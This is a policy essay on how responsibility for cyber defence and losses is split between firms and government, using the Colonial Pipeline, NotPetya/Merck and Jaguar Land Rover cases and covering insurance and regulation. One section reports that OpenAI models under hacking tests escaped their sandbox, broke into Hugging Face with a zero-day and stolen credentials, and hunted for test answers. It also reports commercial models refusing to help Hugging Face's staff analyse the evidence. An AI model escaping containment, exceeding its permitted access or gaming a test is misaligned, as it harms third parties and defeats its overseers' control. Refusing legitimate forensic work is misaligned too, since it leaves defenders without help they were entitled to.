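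The FBI publicly named DarkSide on 10 May. Biden said that day that there was no evidence so far that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with criminals on its territory. Senator Rob Portman went further at the June hearing, saying that such gangs often operate with at least the tacit approval of the governments that host them. But tolerating a gang is different from directing it, and DarkSide does not count as a state attacker on the evidence the government published. The gang said in a statement that it wanted to make money and not to cause problems for society.

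Blount decided on the evening of 7 May to negotiate, and Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, worth about $4.4m, the next day. The FBI and CISA advise victims not to pay, because payments encourage more attacks. Blount knew this, but he understood the decision to be the company's alone. He did not yet know how much of the network the attackers had damaged.

A payment like this could help millions of drivers by getting the pipeline running sooner, but the money would also help criminals attack other companies. Blount said he had put the country's interests first. It is unclear how much the payment helped, because Colonial had good backups and the key from DarkSide worked imperfectly. A month later the company was still bringing seven finance systems back online.

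Sony decided whether to release the film, and Colonial decided whether to pay the ransom. These were the decisions that mattered most to the public, but officials could only advise the companies beforehand or criticise them afterwards. Neither company had the information or the mandate to weigh the national interest, but the law left the choice to them. It still lets a company pay a ransom unless the recipient is under sanctions.

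On 7 June the Justice Department announced that it had seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins paid in ransom. Anyone can follow bitcoin payments on a public ledger, and the FBI had traced these to an address for which it had the private key, the secret code needed to spend the money. It did not explain how it had obtained the key. Bitcoin's price had fallen since the payment, so the seized coins were worth only about $2.3m.

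DarkSide announced in mid-May it was closing down. By October, CISA, the FBI and the NSA were warning about a gang called BlackMatter, which they thought might be DarkSide under a new name. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another gang, and a White House official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack. The U.S. government recovered more from DarkSide than it ever did from North Korea, but it was less sure whom to punish.

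### Compulsory rules for pipelines

Congress gave TSA the power to regulate pipeline security in 2007, but the agency relied on voluntary guidelines for the next fourteen years, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. TSA issued its first mandatory cybersecurity directive on 26 May 2021, 19 days after Colonial found the ransom note.

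Under that directive, owners of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, a limit TSA later extended to 24. They also had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and compare their practices with TSA's recommendations. A second directive followed in July. Security Magazine's *TSA announces new cybersecurity regulations for critical pipeline owners and operators* describes it as requiring urgently needed protections against intrusions. The directive also required a review of each company's network design, the sort of review that Colonial had postponed.

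The Federal Register's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) gives the official reason for these orders: the attack had disrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast and shown how much damage such attacks could do to the country's infrastructure and economy. The directives apply to pipelines that TSA has designated as critical, and the owners' duties are the same whether an attack comes from a criminal gang or a foreign military.

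This makes Colonial a precedent for public action based on an attack's consequences rather than on who carried it out. An earlier case supports this reading. On the day TSA announced the second directive, CISA and the FBI disclosed that Chinese state hackers had targeted 23 American gas pipeline operators between 2011 and 2013 and got into at least 13 of them. The agencies believed that China wanted to be able to damage the pipelines later. Although a foreign state was responsible, the campaign did not stop the flow of gas, and TSA kept its guidelines voluntary. TSA issued compulsory rules only after criminals had caused a shortage.

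One could object that this was poor judgement rather than a principle, because a state preparing to sabotage pipelines is arguably more dangerous than a gang that wants to be paid, and regulators should not wait for queues at petrol stations. But that objection also rests on the consequences of an attack. The Chinese campaign mattered because of what the hackers might have done to the gas supply, and a criminal with the same access would be nearly as worrying.

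**The rules since 2021.** Pipeline companies complained that the second directive specified in too much detail what they had to do. In July 2022, TSA (2022) revised it to require outcomes rather than specific methods. Rosenzweig saw some merit in this kind of rule.

A later version took effect in May 2025. According to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by a company that sells security for industrial systems, owners must have a plan for:

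- identifying their critical computer systems
- separating those systems from other networks
- controlling who has access
- monitoring continuously for intruders

The requirement for separate networks addresses the uncertainty that led Colonial to shut down. An operator that is confident an infection in its office computers cannot reach the pipeline's controls may be able to keep the fuel flowing.

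These directives are emergency orders that TSA can issue without first asking for public comment, and it has had to keep renewing them. TSA (2024) proposed a permanent rule in November 2024 that would also cover railways. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity: Considerations on Regulatory Harmonization* (2026) still listed it as a proposal in June 2026. In paperwork from January, TSA (2026) still treated reporting information under the second series of directives as mandatory.

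The slow progress of the permanent rule partly supports Larry Clinton's complaint that regulators cannot keep up with attackers. But TSA issued its first directive less than three weeks after the attack. It was slow before the attack, when it did not use its power to act, and again when it followed the ordinary procedure of asking those affected for their views on the permanent rule.

TSA's rules cannot prevent every shutdown. Geller (2026), in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, reports that federal policy has moved from prevention towards resilience. Keeping services running is difficult, however. Colonial's staff could run only small parts of the pipeline by hand, and Blount told senators that many of the people who had once operated such systems manually had retired.

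### Reporting attacks under the 2022 law

In 2021, CISA had no general power to make a company report an attack. Its acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators that he did not think Colonial would have contacted CISA if the FBI had not brought the agency in. Blount disputed this, saying the company would have called CISA itself if the FBI had not already promised to. But a less cooperative company would not have had to call. Gary Peters, the committee's chairman, said he was already working on legislation.

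The result was the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. It set the 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines mentioned earlier. Unlike the pipeline directives, it does not require companies to protect their networks in any particular way. It also does not prohibit ransom payments.

CISA has to write the detailed rule before any of this takes effect. Its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). One of those sectors, commercial facilities, includes film studios, so a studio the size of Sony Pictures would probably have to report an attack like the one in 2014.

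Companies would also have to keep records of an incident for two years. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) explains that CISA could subpoena organisations that fail to report, and the government could go to court to enforce the subpoenas. This would partly address the problem of companies controlling the evidence of their own failures, but it cannot help with records that a company does not have, such as Microsoft's missing logs.

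Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA missed the rule's legal deadline of October 2025 and then set a target of May 2026. A lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding forced the agency to postpone its public meetings that spring, and more than 1,200 people took part when it held them in June. CISA missed its next target, September, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October.

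MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 11 November, with its final terms and effective date unknown. CISA had released a more detailed incident reporting form two days earlier, but companies that the rule would cover can choose whether to use it, unless another rule applies to them. More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, nobody has to report anything under it.

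Industry objected mainly to the cost of reporting and the overlap with other federal rules. The Congressional Research Service describes three cybersecurity rules from agencies within the Department of Homeland Security, covering ports and shipping, surface transport, and critical infrastructure in general, each with its own definitions and deadlines. A pipeline owner might have to report the same incident on two timetables. CISA can exempt companies that report to another agency with which it has an information-sharing agreement, so the agencies can avoid this duplication if they cooperate.

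Prompt reporting of an attack is most useful to other companies. Other pipeline operators received Colonial's information within days because Colonial chose to share it. A company that stays silent for fear of lawsuits can leave the next victim exposed to the same attack. Compulsory reporting is therefore easier to justify economically than most security rules, even for companies like Sony whose breaches do little direct harm to outsiders.

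### The two responses by task

| Task | Sony Pictures, 2014 | Colonial Pipeline, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing entry | Sony alone, with no new federal duty afterwards | Colonial alone, under voluntary guidelines that TSA replaced with compulsory rules |
| Detecting entry | Nobody in time; the NSA saw the emails but not their importance | Nobody in time; an employee found the ransom note |
| Removing the intruder | Sony and Mandiant, with help from the FBI | Colonial and its hired specialists, with help from the FBI and CISA |
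| Naming the attacker | The FBI, after 25 days | The FBI, after three days |
| Deterring the next attack | Sanctions within six weeks and criminal charges in 2018 | Seizure of most of the ransom and pressure on Russia |
| Bearing the loss | Sony and its employees | Colonial and fuel buyers, with waivers to ease the shortage |

The government did not defend either company's network before the attack, so neither case shows whether it could have done so successfully. The cases also don't show how a well-defended company would have fared, because Colonial had left an old account open and Sony was apparently not monitoring all its equipment. These lapses make it hard to blame either loss entirely on the attacker's skill.

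The comparison also cannot show how much the attacker's identity mattered to the response, because the attacks had different consequences. A foreign state attacked Sony without interrupting any essential service, while the criminal attack on Colonial did interrupt one. The Chinese campaign against gas pipelines suggests that consequences mattered more than the attacker's identity in the decision to impose compulsory rules, but it is only one case, and the hackers did no visible damage.

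The division of responsibility between company and government would be hardest to apply in a case that combined features of both attacks. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that hid its traffic in American home routers, has already broken into critical infrastructure. If it cut off fuel or electricity during a crisis over Taiwan, the government would presumably relax its rules to get supplies moving, as it did after the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021, and punish the state responsible, as it did after the Sony attack in 2015. Neither precedent shows whether officials would also offer to help run an energy company's network, or whether the company would have to let them in.

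## Who pays when defence fails

A government could leave companies to defend their own networks and still pay for the damage when a foreign state gets through. Britain did something similar during the Second World War, when it compensated the owners of bombed buildings through a public scheme to which property owners had to contribute. The United States has no such scheme for cyberattacks, so insurers, companies and courts have had to work out who pays.

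### Merck's claim for NotPetya

The best-known dispute concerns the American drug maker Merck, a bystander in Russia's attack on Ukraine. According to the law firm LGWM, NotPetya entered Merck's network on 27 June 2017 through an update to M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian tax software. The program infected 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Merck Cyberattack Damages Don't Fall Within Policy Exclusion for Hostile/Warlike Action* (2023). It eventually reached more than 40,000.

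Merck put its losses at about $1.4bn. It claimed under its "all risks" property policies, which cover any cause of damage they do not specifically exclude. Those policies provided up to $1.75bn of cover from 26 insurers. Most of the insurers reserved the right to refuse payment, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government in peace or war, and Merck sued them.

The insurers' consultant, Kroll, reported that Russia had probably orchestrated the attack, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023). But the case depended on what "warlike" meant, and in January 2022 a New Jersey trial judge ruled for Merck. The law firm DAC Beachcroft's *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023) calls the judgment "sparsely reasoned". It explains that the judge gave great weight to the fact that the policies did not mention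 cyberattacks, a risk both sides knew about.

An appeals court upheld the ruling in Merck's favour on 1 May 2023. It held that courts must read exclusions narrowly and that "hostile or warlike action" requires military action (K&L Gates, *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders*, 2023). The exclusion therefore did not apply to a cyberattack on a non-military company, whether or not a government was behind it.

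By then Merck had settled with many of its insurers, but eight were still disputing the claim. The case ended in a confidential settlement in January 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Reading between the lines of a cyber insurance policy* (2026). New Jersey's highest court therefore never ruled on the question, and the amount Merck received is not public. The appeal ruling is a precedent only in New Jersey and only for that policy wording, which insurers can change.

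### The Lloyd's exclusions

Insurers had started changing their policy wording before the appeal ended. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, began requiring its insurers in 2020 to state whether each policy covers cyberattacks, which Merck's policy had not done. In August 2022 it ordered them to exclude state-backed attacks from every standalone cyber policy starting or renewing from 31 March 2023.

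This exclusion is narrower than its name suggests. Browne Jacobson's *State backed cyber attacks* explains that it must apply to losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures embarrassed the United States but did not significantly impair its ability to function, so a policy with only the minimum exclusion would probably still pay for a similar attack. An attack by China that cut off electricity across several US states would be excluded. Insurers can also exclude more than the minimum. The strictest of the four model clauses that Lloyd's accepted excludes losses from any state's cyber operation.

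Merck's case would be hard to decide under the new rules. NotPetya arguably impaired Ukraine's ability to function, but most of Merck's computers were elsewhere. Lloyd's requires each policy to make clear whether it covers computers outside the country that the attack impaired, so two companies with the same damage could be treated differently. A single company's insurers could also treat the same loss differently, because the requirement applies only at Lloyd's. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) notes this possible mismatch, although Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, has supported the exclusion.

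Lloyd's wanted the exclusion because state attacks can spread so widely that losses could "greatly exceed what the insurance market is able to absorb", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *State backed Cyber Attacks* (2022). Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $100m. It should expect to pay about $1bn a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $2bn in fewer than one year in 500, so it needs only a moderate reserve.

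If all 1,000 companies run the same software, and there is a 1 per cent chance per year that one attack hits all of them, the average cost is still $1bn a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100bn in the other, which would bankrupt it unless it had saved a century of premiums.

The cyber insurance market is small compared with the losses a major attack could cause. Help Net Security puts worldwide cyber premiums at about $16bn in 2024, so Merck's claim alone would have used up almost 9 per cent of them. Lloyd's has modelled an attack on financial payment systems that would cost the world economy about $3.5tn, more than 200 times those premiums. The scenario is not a forecast, and insurers would owe only part of the loss.

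### Making cover depend on the attacker

An exclusion for state attacks requires somebody to establish that a state was responsible. This takes time, and a company with 40,000 ruined machines needs money quickly. Britain and the United States did not publicly blame the Russian military for NotPetya until February 2018, almost eight months after the attack.

If no government names the attacker, the insurer has to prove who it was, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions for "state backed cyber-attack"*. The best evidence may be secret, as some of the FBI's evidence against North Korea was in 2014, so an insurer could be right about the attacker and still lose in court. The victim usually controls the rest of the evidence and has a financial reason not to look closely for signs of a foreign state.

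Under the exclusion, a government that blames a foreign state for a very damaging attack may help insurers avoid paying companies in its own country. Officials deciding whether to accuse a state publicly would have to weigh victims' insurance claims alongside intelligence sources and diplomatic relations. If a gang worked for Russian intelligence only part of the time, insurers and victims would also argue over whether the state had "backed" a particular attack.

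Insurers could avoid much of this by limiting cover according to the size of an attack. A policy might pay in full for ordinary attacks and pay less if a single attack cost the whole market more than, say, $10bn. This would address the danger that worries Lloyd's, since a criminal attack through widely used software could bankrupt insurers just as a state's could. The worst-hit companies would be left short of money, but they would not have to wait for an intelligence agency to decide whom to blame.

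### A backstop like the one for terrorism

One proposal for losses that insurers will not cover is a public backstop, in which the government promises to pay part of insurers' losses above some level. The usual model is the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002. In Snape (2026), *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop*, an industry spokesman recalls that insurers stopped covering terrorism almost immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which froze lending and construction. TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism cover, and the government shares the cost of a very large attack with them.

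GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (2025), from the congressional watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, sets out how the programme works:

1. The Treasury secretary certifies that an event was an act of terrorism.
2. If insured losses exceed $200m, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance.
3. The government pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above that, and the insurer pays the rest.
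4. Neither the government nor insurers pay for total insured losses above $100bn in a year.
5. After some events the Treasury must recover money through a surcharge on commercial policies.

For example, an insurer with $1bn of premiums and $2bn of losses would pay a deductible of $200m. The government would then pay 80 per cent of the remaining $1.8bn, or $1.44bn, and the insurer would pay $560m in total.

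Treasury clarified in 2021 that the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program can cover cyber policies, but few cyberattacks would qualify. According to GAO, an attack must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, it must aim to coerce Americans or influence their government, and the damage must generally happen in the United States. NotPetya would probably have failed the second requirement because its target was Ukraine, and part of Merck's damage was abroad. Ransomware attacks may also fail the second requirement because, as GAO notes, the gangs may want only money.

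Even certification under TRIA would not help a company whose policy excludes state attacks, because the programme reimburses insurers only for claims they pay under their own policies. A backstop for state cyberattacks would therefore have to require insurers to offer the cover, as TRIA did for terrorism.

Congress is renewing TRIA without resolving this. The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate passed its own extension on 28 September without a recorded vote, according to Hemenway (2026), *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. The two chambers still had to agree on one text. Their main differences concern the minimum loss for certification and the notice Treasury must give, and neither would bring most cyberattacks under the programme. Senator Elizabeth Warren supports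 the renewal but considers cyber unfinished business, according to Recamara (2026), *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*.

A separate cyber backstop is further away. In June 2022 GAO asked Treasury and CISA to jointly assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks on critical infrastructure warrant one. Treasury invited comments that September and held a conference in May 2024, but as of April 2025 it had not said when it would finish the assessment.

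Supporters of TRIA point out that no event has triggered it, so it has cost taxpayers almost nothing. A cyber version would probably cost more. Destructive programs rarely spread around the world, but WannaCry and NotPetya both did within two months in 2017.

### The guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover

Governments can also wait for an attack and then decide whether to help. In September 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) for weeks and left many of its suppliers close to collapse. On 28 September the UK government announced that it would guarantee a commercial bank loan of up to £1.5bn, which JLR would repay over five years. Computing's *Government issues £1.5bn loan guarantee to JLR after cyberattack halts production* calls this the first known case of the British government helping a company financially because of a cyberattack.

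A guarantee is much less generous than an insurance payment, because JLR would still owe the whole loan and taxpayers would pay only if it defaulted. If there were a 5 per cent chance of default and the bank then recovered nothing, the guarantee would cost taxpayers £75m on average. It mainly helped JLR borrow quickly enough to keep its suppliers in business, and the company still bore the loss from the attack.

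The government did not blame a foreign state for the attack, and did not need to, because ministers were worried about jobs and exports, much as American officials were worried about petrol after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Helping companies on economic grounds avoids having to prove who the attacker was. But it means that help depends on how much a company matters to the economy, and a supplier with 50 employees that loses everything in a similar attack is unlikely to get any.

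Mahajan (2025), in *UK Government Backs £1.5bn Loan Guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover*, reports that the deal also fell outside the normal risk criteria of UK Export Finance, the agency that provided the guarantee, so the minister had to give it formal instructions. Improvised support lets a government respond to the facts of a case, but it comes too late to require the company to improve its security before the attack.

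### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. It is the main objection to a public backstop and also applies to private insurance. Suppose a security control costs $5m and cuts a company's chance of a $100m loss from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. An uninsured company would install it because it prevents $10m in losses on average, but an insured company might not.

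Each premium in this table equals the insurer's average payout once the company has made its choice. Under the first three policies, the insurer charges the same premium with or without the control because it cannot check whether the company has it in place.

| Arrangement | Expected cost without the control | Expected cost with the control | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20m | $15m | Installs |
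| Full cover for a $20m premium | $20m | $25m | Declines |
| Company pays the first $20m of a loss, with a $16m premium | $20m | $23m | Declines |
| Company pays the first $60m of a loss, with a $4m premium | $16m | $15m | Installs |
| Full cover, with a premium of $20m without the control and $10m with it | $20m | $15m | Installs |
| Cover only if the control is in place, with a $10m premium | $30m | $15m | Installs |

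A deductible restores a company's reason to take care only if it is large, but a large deductible leaves the company with little protection. Insurers pay TRIA's deductible, which gives them a reason to choose their customers carefully but affects those customers only indirectly.

**Premiums.** Charging careless companies more works well if insurers can identify them and are willing to do so. Help Net Security reports that US cyber insurance prices fell for eleven quarters in a row while reported losses rose, which suggests that insurers have been competing for customers more than pricing their risks. TRIA does even less to reward care. Its surcharge protects taxpayers, but companies with excellent security pay it too. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* reports that a House committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment to cut the government's share of losses to 70 per cent and study an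 annual fee for insurers.

An insurer can refuse to pay a company that lacked basic controls. Many insurers already ask more than fifty questions about backups, updates and other matters, and a company can later lose its cover over a wrong answer. Help Net Security cites analyses in which insurers denied between 40 and 44 per cent of cyber claims. Some of those companies had surely been careless, but a company cannot rely on cover it may lose because an employee misunderstood a question. A public backstop could reduce this risk by checking evidence of a company's controls before an attack. Chase Cunningham, a former NSA analyst, wants the backstop to require proof of minimum controls and to leave companies and insurers bearing meaningful losses.

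Moral hazard is a weaker objection when the attacker is a state that will find another way in, because insurance does not discourage precautions that were not worth taking anyway. But some precautions limit the damage from any attacker. Merck could not have known that M.E.Doc's update was dangerous, but a company that divides its network into separate sections and keeps offline backups will lose less to a program like NotPetya. A backstop should require those measures even if it covers only attacks by states.

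### The limits of private cover

Private insurers can carry the cost of a state attack on one company, or on a few. Sony's clean-up cost tens of millions of dollars, an ordinary commercial loss, and whether the hackers worked for North Korea or for themselves matters little to an insurer's solvency. Even Merck's claim was manageable when 26 insurers shared it. The danger of huge simultaneous losses therefore does not justify excluding every state attack from a policy.

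Insurers cannot promise to pay for an attack that cripples thousands of companies at once, or for sabotage of power and fuel supplies during a war. Without a government commitment made in advance, the victims will bear those losses unless ministers decide to rescue them, and ministers are most likely to rescue large companies. A backstop agreed beforehand would be fairer to small companies and would let the government require companies to take reasonable care in return, which it cannot do after an attack.

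Some losses fall outside any such arrangement. Insurance compensates the policyholder, so a policy covering Colonial Pipeline's lost sales would not have compensated drivers who could not buy petrol. An insurer could pay an aircraft maker for a stolen design, or an AI developer for stolen model weights, but the foreign military that took them would still have them.

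## Rules for drawing the line between firm and government

Insurance can restore a company's finances after an attack, but someone still has to keep attackers out, remove the ones who get in and deter future attacks. Companies and officials have proposed or used five main rules for dividing this work between firms and government.

| Rule | How it divides the work | Who supports or uses it |
|---|---|---|
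| By attacker | Companies handle criminals and the government handles foreign states | Infrastructure companies, in evidence to Congress |
| By consequence | The government steps in where an attack would harm the whole country | American pipeline regulators since 2021 |
| By task | Companies protect networks and detect intruders; governments pursue and deter attackers | The White House in 2023 |
| By level of threat | Companies meet a set standard and the government covers whatever lies above it | The Internet Security Alliance |
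| By contract | Companies that serve the government accept its security rules and get its help | The Pentagon |

### A partnership without rules

For years the American and British governments avoided choosing among such rules by calling their arrangement with companies a partnership. Carr compared the two countries' strategies and interviewed officials, infrastructure operators and security firms over 18 months. She found that neither governments nor companies would accept responsibility for national security on private networks. Politicians were reluctant to impose tougher security by law, and some officials denied that the job was theirs. An FBI official told Congress in 2000 that the government had "neither the responsibility nor the expertise" to run companies' systems for them. Companies argued that security good enough for national defence would cost too much and that accepting liability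 would invite lawsuits.

Carr argues that a partnership can work if the partners want the same thing, or if rules bind them when they don't. Governments treat national cybersecurity as a public good, while companies treat it as a matter of cost and reputation, so their partnership needed rules, but it had few. In a 2010 GAO study that Carr cites, four of five critical sectors carried out agreed best practices to a moderate or great degree. The fifth, information technology, showed little or no commitment, although the other four depended on its products.

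Carr's evidence ends in 2015, before the pipeline directives and the incident-reporting law, and the rules for some companies have become firmer since. She also used her anonymous interviews mainly to support her reading of official documents. Her finding still matters when choosing a rule, because a rule that either side can disown after a breach would leave the situation much as she described it.

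### Why the attacker rule comes too late

Industry proposed the attacker rule to Congress, and the complaint behind it is still common. Gann, chief public policy officer at the security software company Trellix, writes in *Closing the implementation gap in America's cyber strategy* that American companies fight hackers backed by foreign governments "largely on their own".

But companies have to defend themselves before anyone knows who is attacking. This table covers the cases already described and a new one from July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

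| Attack | When the defence had to work | When the public learned who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | September to November 2014 | 19 December 2014 |
| Colonial Pipeline | 29 April to 7 May 2021 | 10 May 2021 |
| NotPetya | Within minutes on 27 June 2017 | February 2018 |
| Volt Typhoon | Over at least five years, in some networks | May 2023 |
| Hugging Face | Before 16 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 |

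In every case, the defence had succeeded or failed before the public knew who the attacker was. Governments sometimes know more than they publish, but this did not help Sony defend itself.

Carr uses Sony to show how the attacker rule works in practice. Security specialists at first thought an insider was the most likely culprit, and attention later moved to North Korea. Under the rule, the job of defending Sony's network would have passed from the company to the government when the FBI announced that North Korea was responsible, after the damage was done.

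If the government tried to make the rule work by monitoring every network for attacks by foreign states, it would have to examine every intrusion to find out which ones came from states. It would end up detecting intrusions for the whole economy, including those by criminals.

A rule based on the attacker's identity would work better if it used the likely attacker instead of the actual one. A telecom company that runs wiretap systems can expect Chinese spies, and a studio making a comedy about killing Kim Jong-un could perhaps have expected North Korean ones. Companies and officials can judge this in advance, but this amounts to judging how skilled and persistent an attacker the company should prepare for, which makes it a version of the threat-level rule.

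The FBI has less need to sort attackers into types. In its September 2026 strategy, the FBI says that one intrusion can be a crime, an intelligence operation and a national security threat at once, and that it has the authority to deal with all three.

The attacker's identity matters when officials decide how to respond. They can arrest a criminal on holiday abroad, but they need sanctions or diplomacy for a foreign government. Identity also matters to the August 2026 programme for private hacking, which targets criminals and mostly leaves foreign states to officials. Slow attribution does less damage here because officials choose a target before the operation starts and can wait until they are sure. Geller (2026), in *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*, reports that the director, Sean Cairncross, thinks the programme will benefit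 all Americans. Cairncross also wants companies to attend to security basics, which are the same whoever the attacker is.

### An attacker that was neither a state nor a criminal

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. The models were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, got online and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. They used a zero-day and stolen credentials, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), and no human directed the attack.

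Hugging Face defended its own network. Its AI-assisted detection system first flagged the intrusion, and the company hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Elastic, a security software company, dates that disclosure to 16 July. At that point Hugging Face did not know which AI model was behind the attack, SecurityBrief UK reported. Commercial AI models had refused to help its staff analyse the evidence because their requests looked like requests for help with hacking.

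OpenAI found out almost by accident that its own models were the attacker, and by then Hugging Face had already cut off the access they used. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials after an internal investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July. Most public information about the attack comes from the two companies, although OpenAI later asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

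The attacker rule gives no answer in this case, because no foreign state was involved and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack. Someone could treat the break-in as a crime until proved otherwise and leave it to Hugging Face, but then the attacker's identity would not affect who defends.

All five rules divide the work between the victim and the government, so they leave out third parties such as OpenAI, which could probably have prevented this attack more cheaply than anyone else. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party in this position the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued that the law should often make it bear the loss. The maker of M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian tax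 software that carried NotPetya, was in a similar position, though it was also a victim of the Russian hackers.

### Judging by consequence

A regulator can apply the consequence rule before an attack because it depends on what a company does. Colonial was carrying much of the East Coast's fuel long before hackers stole its password. Under the consequence rule, TSA could have made its rules compulsory then, but it waited until after the shortage. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) says more generally that rules work best when regulators put them in place well before a crisis.

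"Harm to the whole country" is a vague test, but the earlier examples make it more precise. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which a precaution cuts the chance of a breach, and *C* its cost. The government has a reason to step in when:

Δ*p* × company's loss < *C* < Δ*p* × society's loss

The company will buy the precaution anyway if *C* is below the first figure, and nobody should buy it if *C* is above the second. The $15m control in the earlier example costs an amount between the two figures for a pipeline but more than both for a film studio, so the government should leave the studio alone. The government would apply the test to each precaution separately, so it could reasonably regulate a pipeline's network design and ignore the software on the receptionist's computer.

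Regulators will rarely have good estimates of society's loss, so they use lists of critical sectors, which are incomplete. An American regulator drawing up a list in early 2017 would hardly have included a Ukrainian tax program, and one in early 2026 might well have left out a website for sharing AI models. The consequence rule therefore works better for pipelines and power stations than for suppliers whose importance becomes clear only when something goes wrong.

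It also leaves open what the government should do about a company that qualifies. Setting a standard, paying for guards and taking over the network would all count as stepping in.

### Judging by task

The White House's 2023 strategy gives the clearest official version of the task rule. Owners and operators share responsibility for protecting their systems with the technology companies that build and service them. The government protects its own systems, makes sure that private owners protect theirs, and does work that only a government can do, such as diplomacy, intelligence, economic penalties, law enforcement and disruptive operations. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the Justice Department leads the pursuit of the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security leads help for the victim, and the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

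This rule closely follows existing law and describes fairly well what happened after all five attacks, but it sets no required level of effort. Under this rule, Colonial was responsible for protecting its network and did so badly, but the rule gives no way to decide whether that was acceptable.

The National Interest's *How America Can Better Leverage the Private Sector Against Cyber Threats* argues against dividing cyber defense between firms and government. It credits private companies with exposing and shutting down the SolarWinds campaign, and says Microsoft did most of the disruption in four days by using its lawyers and its control of Windows. It argues that companies can quickly identify a hacking group or its country from the data they collect, while governments are better at the slower work of identifying individuals. The article therefore proposes "shared command and control", with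 the operators of the most important infrastructure as equal partners.

The SolarWinds example is good evidence that companies can do some of the pursuing, as are Microsoft's court cases against botnets, but it is weaker evidence for joint command. The article accepts that companies answer to shareholders and the government does not, and equal partners with different goals need somebody to settle their disagreements. Colonial shut down its pipeline in just over an hour. A joint command might have taken longer to agree, and voters would not have known whom to blame for a wrong decision.

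The FBI's clean-up of the routers Volt Typhoon had compromised is an exception to the task rule, because the FBI protected private equipment whose owners had little reason to do the work themselves.

### Judging by level of threat

The Internet Security Alliance's rule has an advantage over the attacker rule because a regulator can describe a level of threat without naming an attacker. Known flaws, stolen passwords and forgotten accounts are below the line, and zero-days, planted employees and corrupted updates from trusted suppliers are above it. The rule therefore places a criminal who uses a zero-day above the line and a Chinese intelligence officer who logs in with a reused password below it.

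The phrase "covers whatever lies above it" is harder to interpret, because the government cannot easily do the extra work itself on a network it doesn't run. It can instead pay the company to do more, bear the loss afterwards, or try to deter the attack. Suppose a $5m precaution would cut the chance of a state breaching a pipeline from 20 per cent to 19 per cent, saving the owner $1m on average and society $10m. The owner has no commercial reason to buy it, but the public would gain, so a subsidy makes most sense in this case.

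Both sides would then have a reason to argue about the line. If full protection costs $30m and the standard requires the company to cover $12m, the government pays $18m. A company that persuades the regulator to lower its share to $6m gets another $6m from the government without becoming any safer. The regulator should therefore set the standard first, without considering any company's request for money.

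Taxpayers do not have to provide all the help. In its 2023 strategy, the White House noted that some sectors have margins too low to easily spend more, and suggested that regulators could allow for security costs in the prices utilities charge or through the tax system. If prices covered these costs, a water company's customers would pay for much of their own protection, though that is hard on a small town with few customers.

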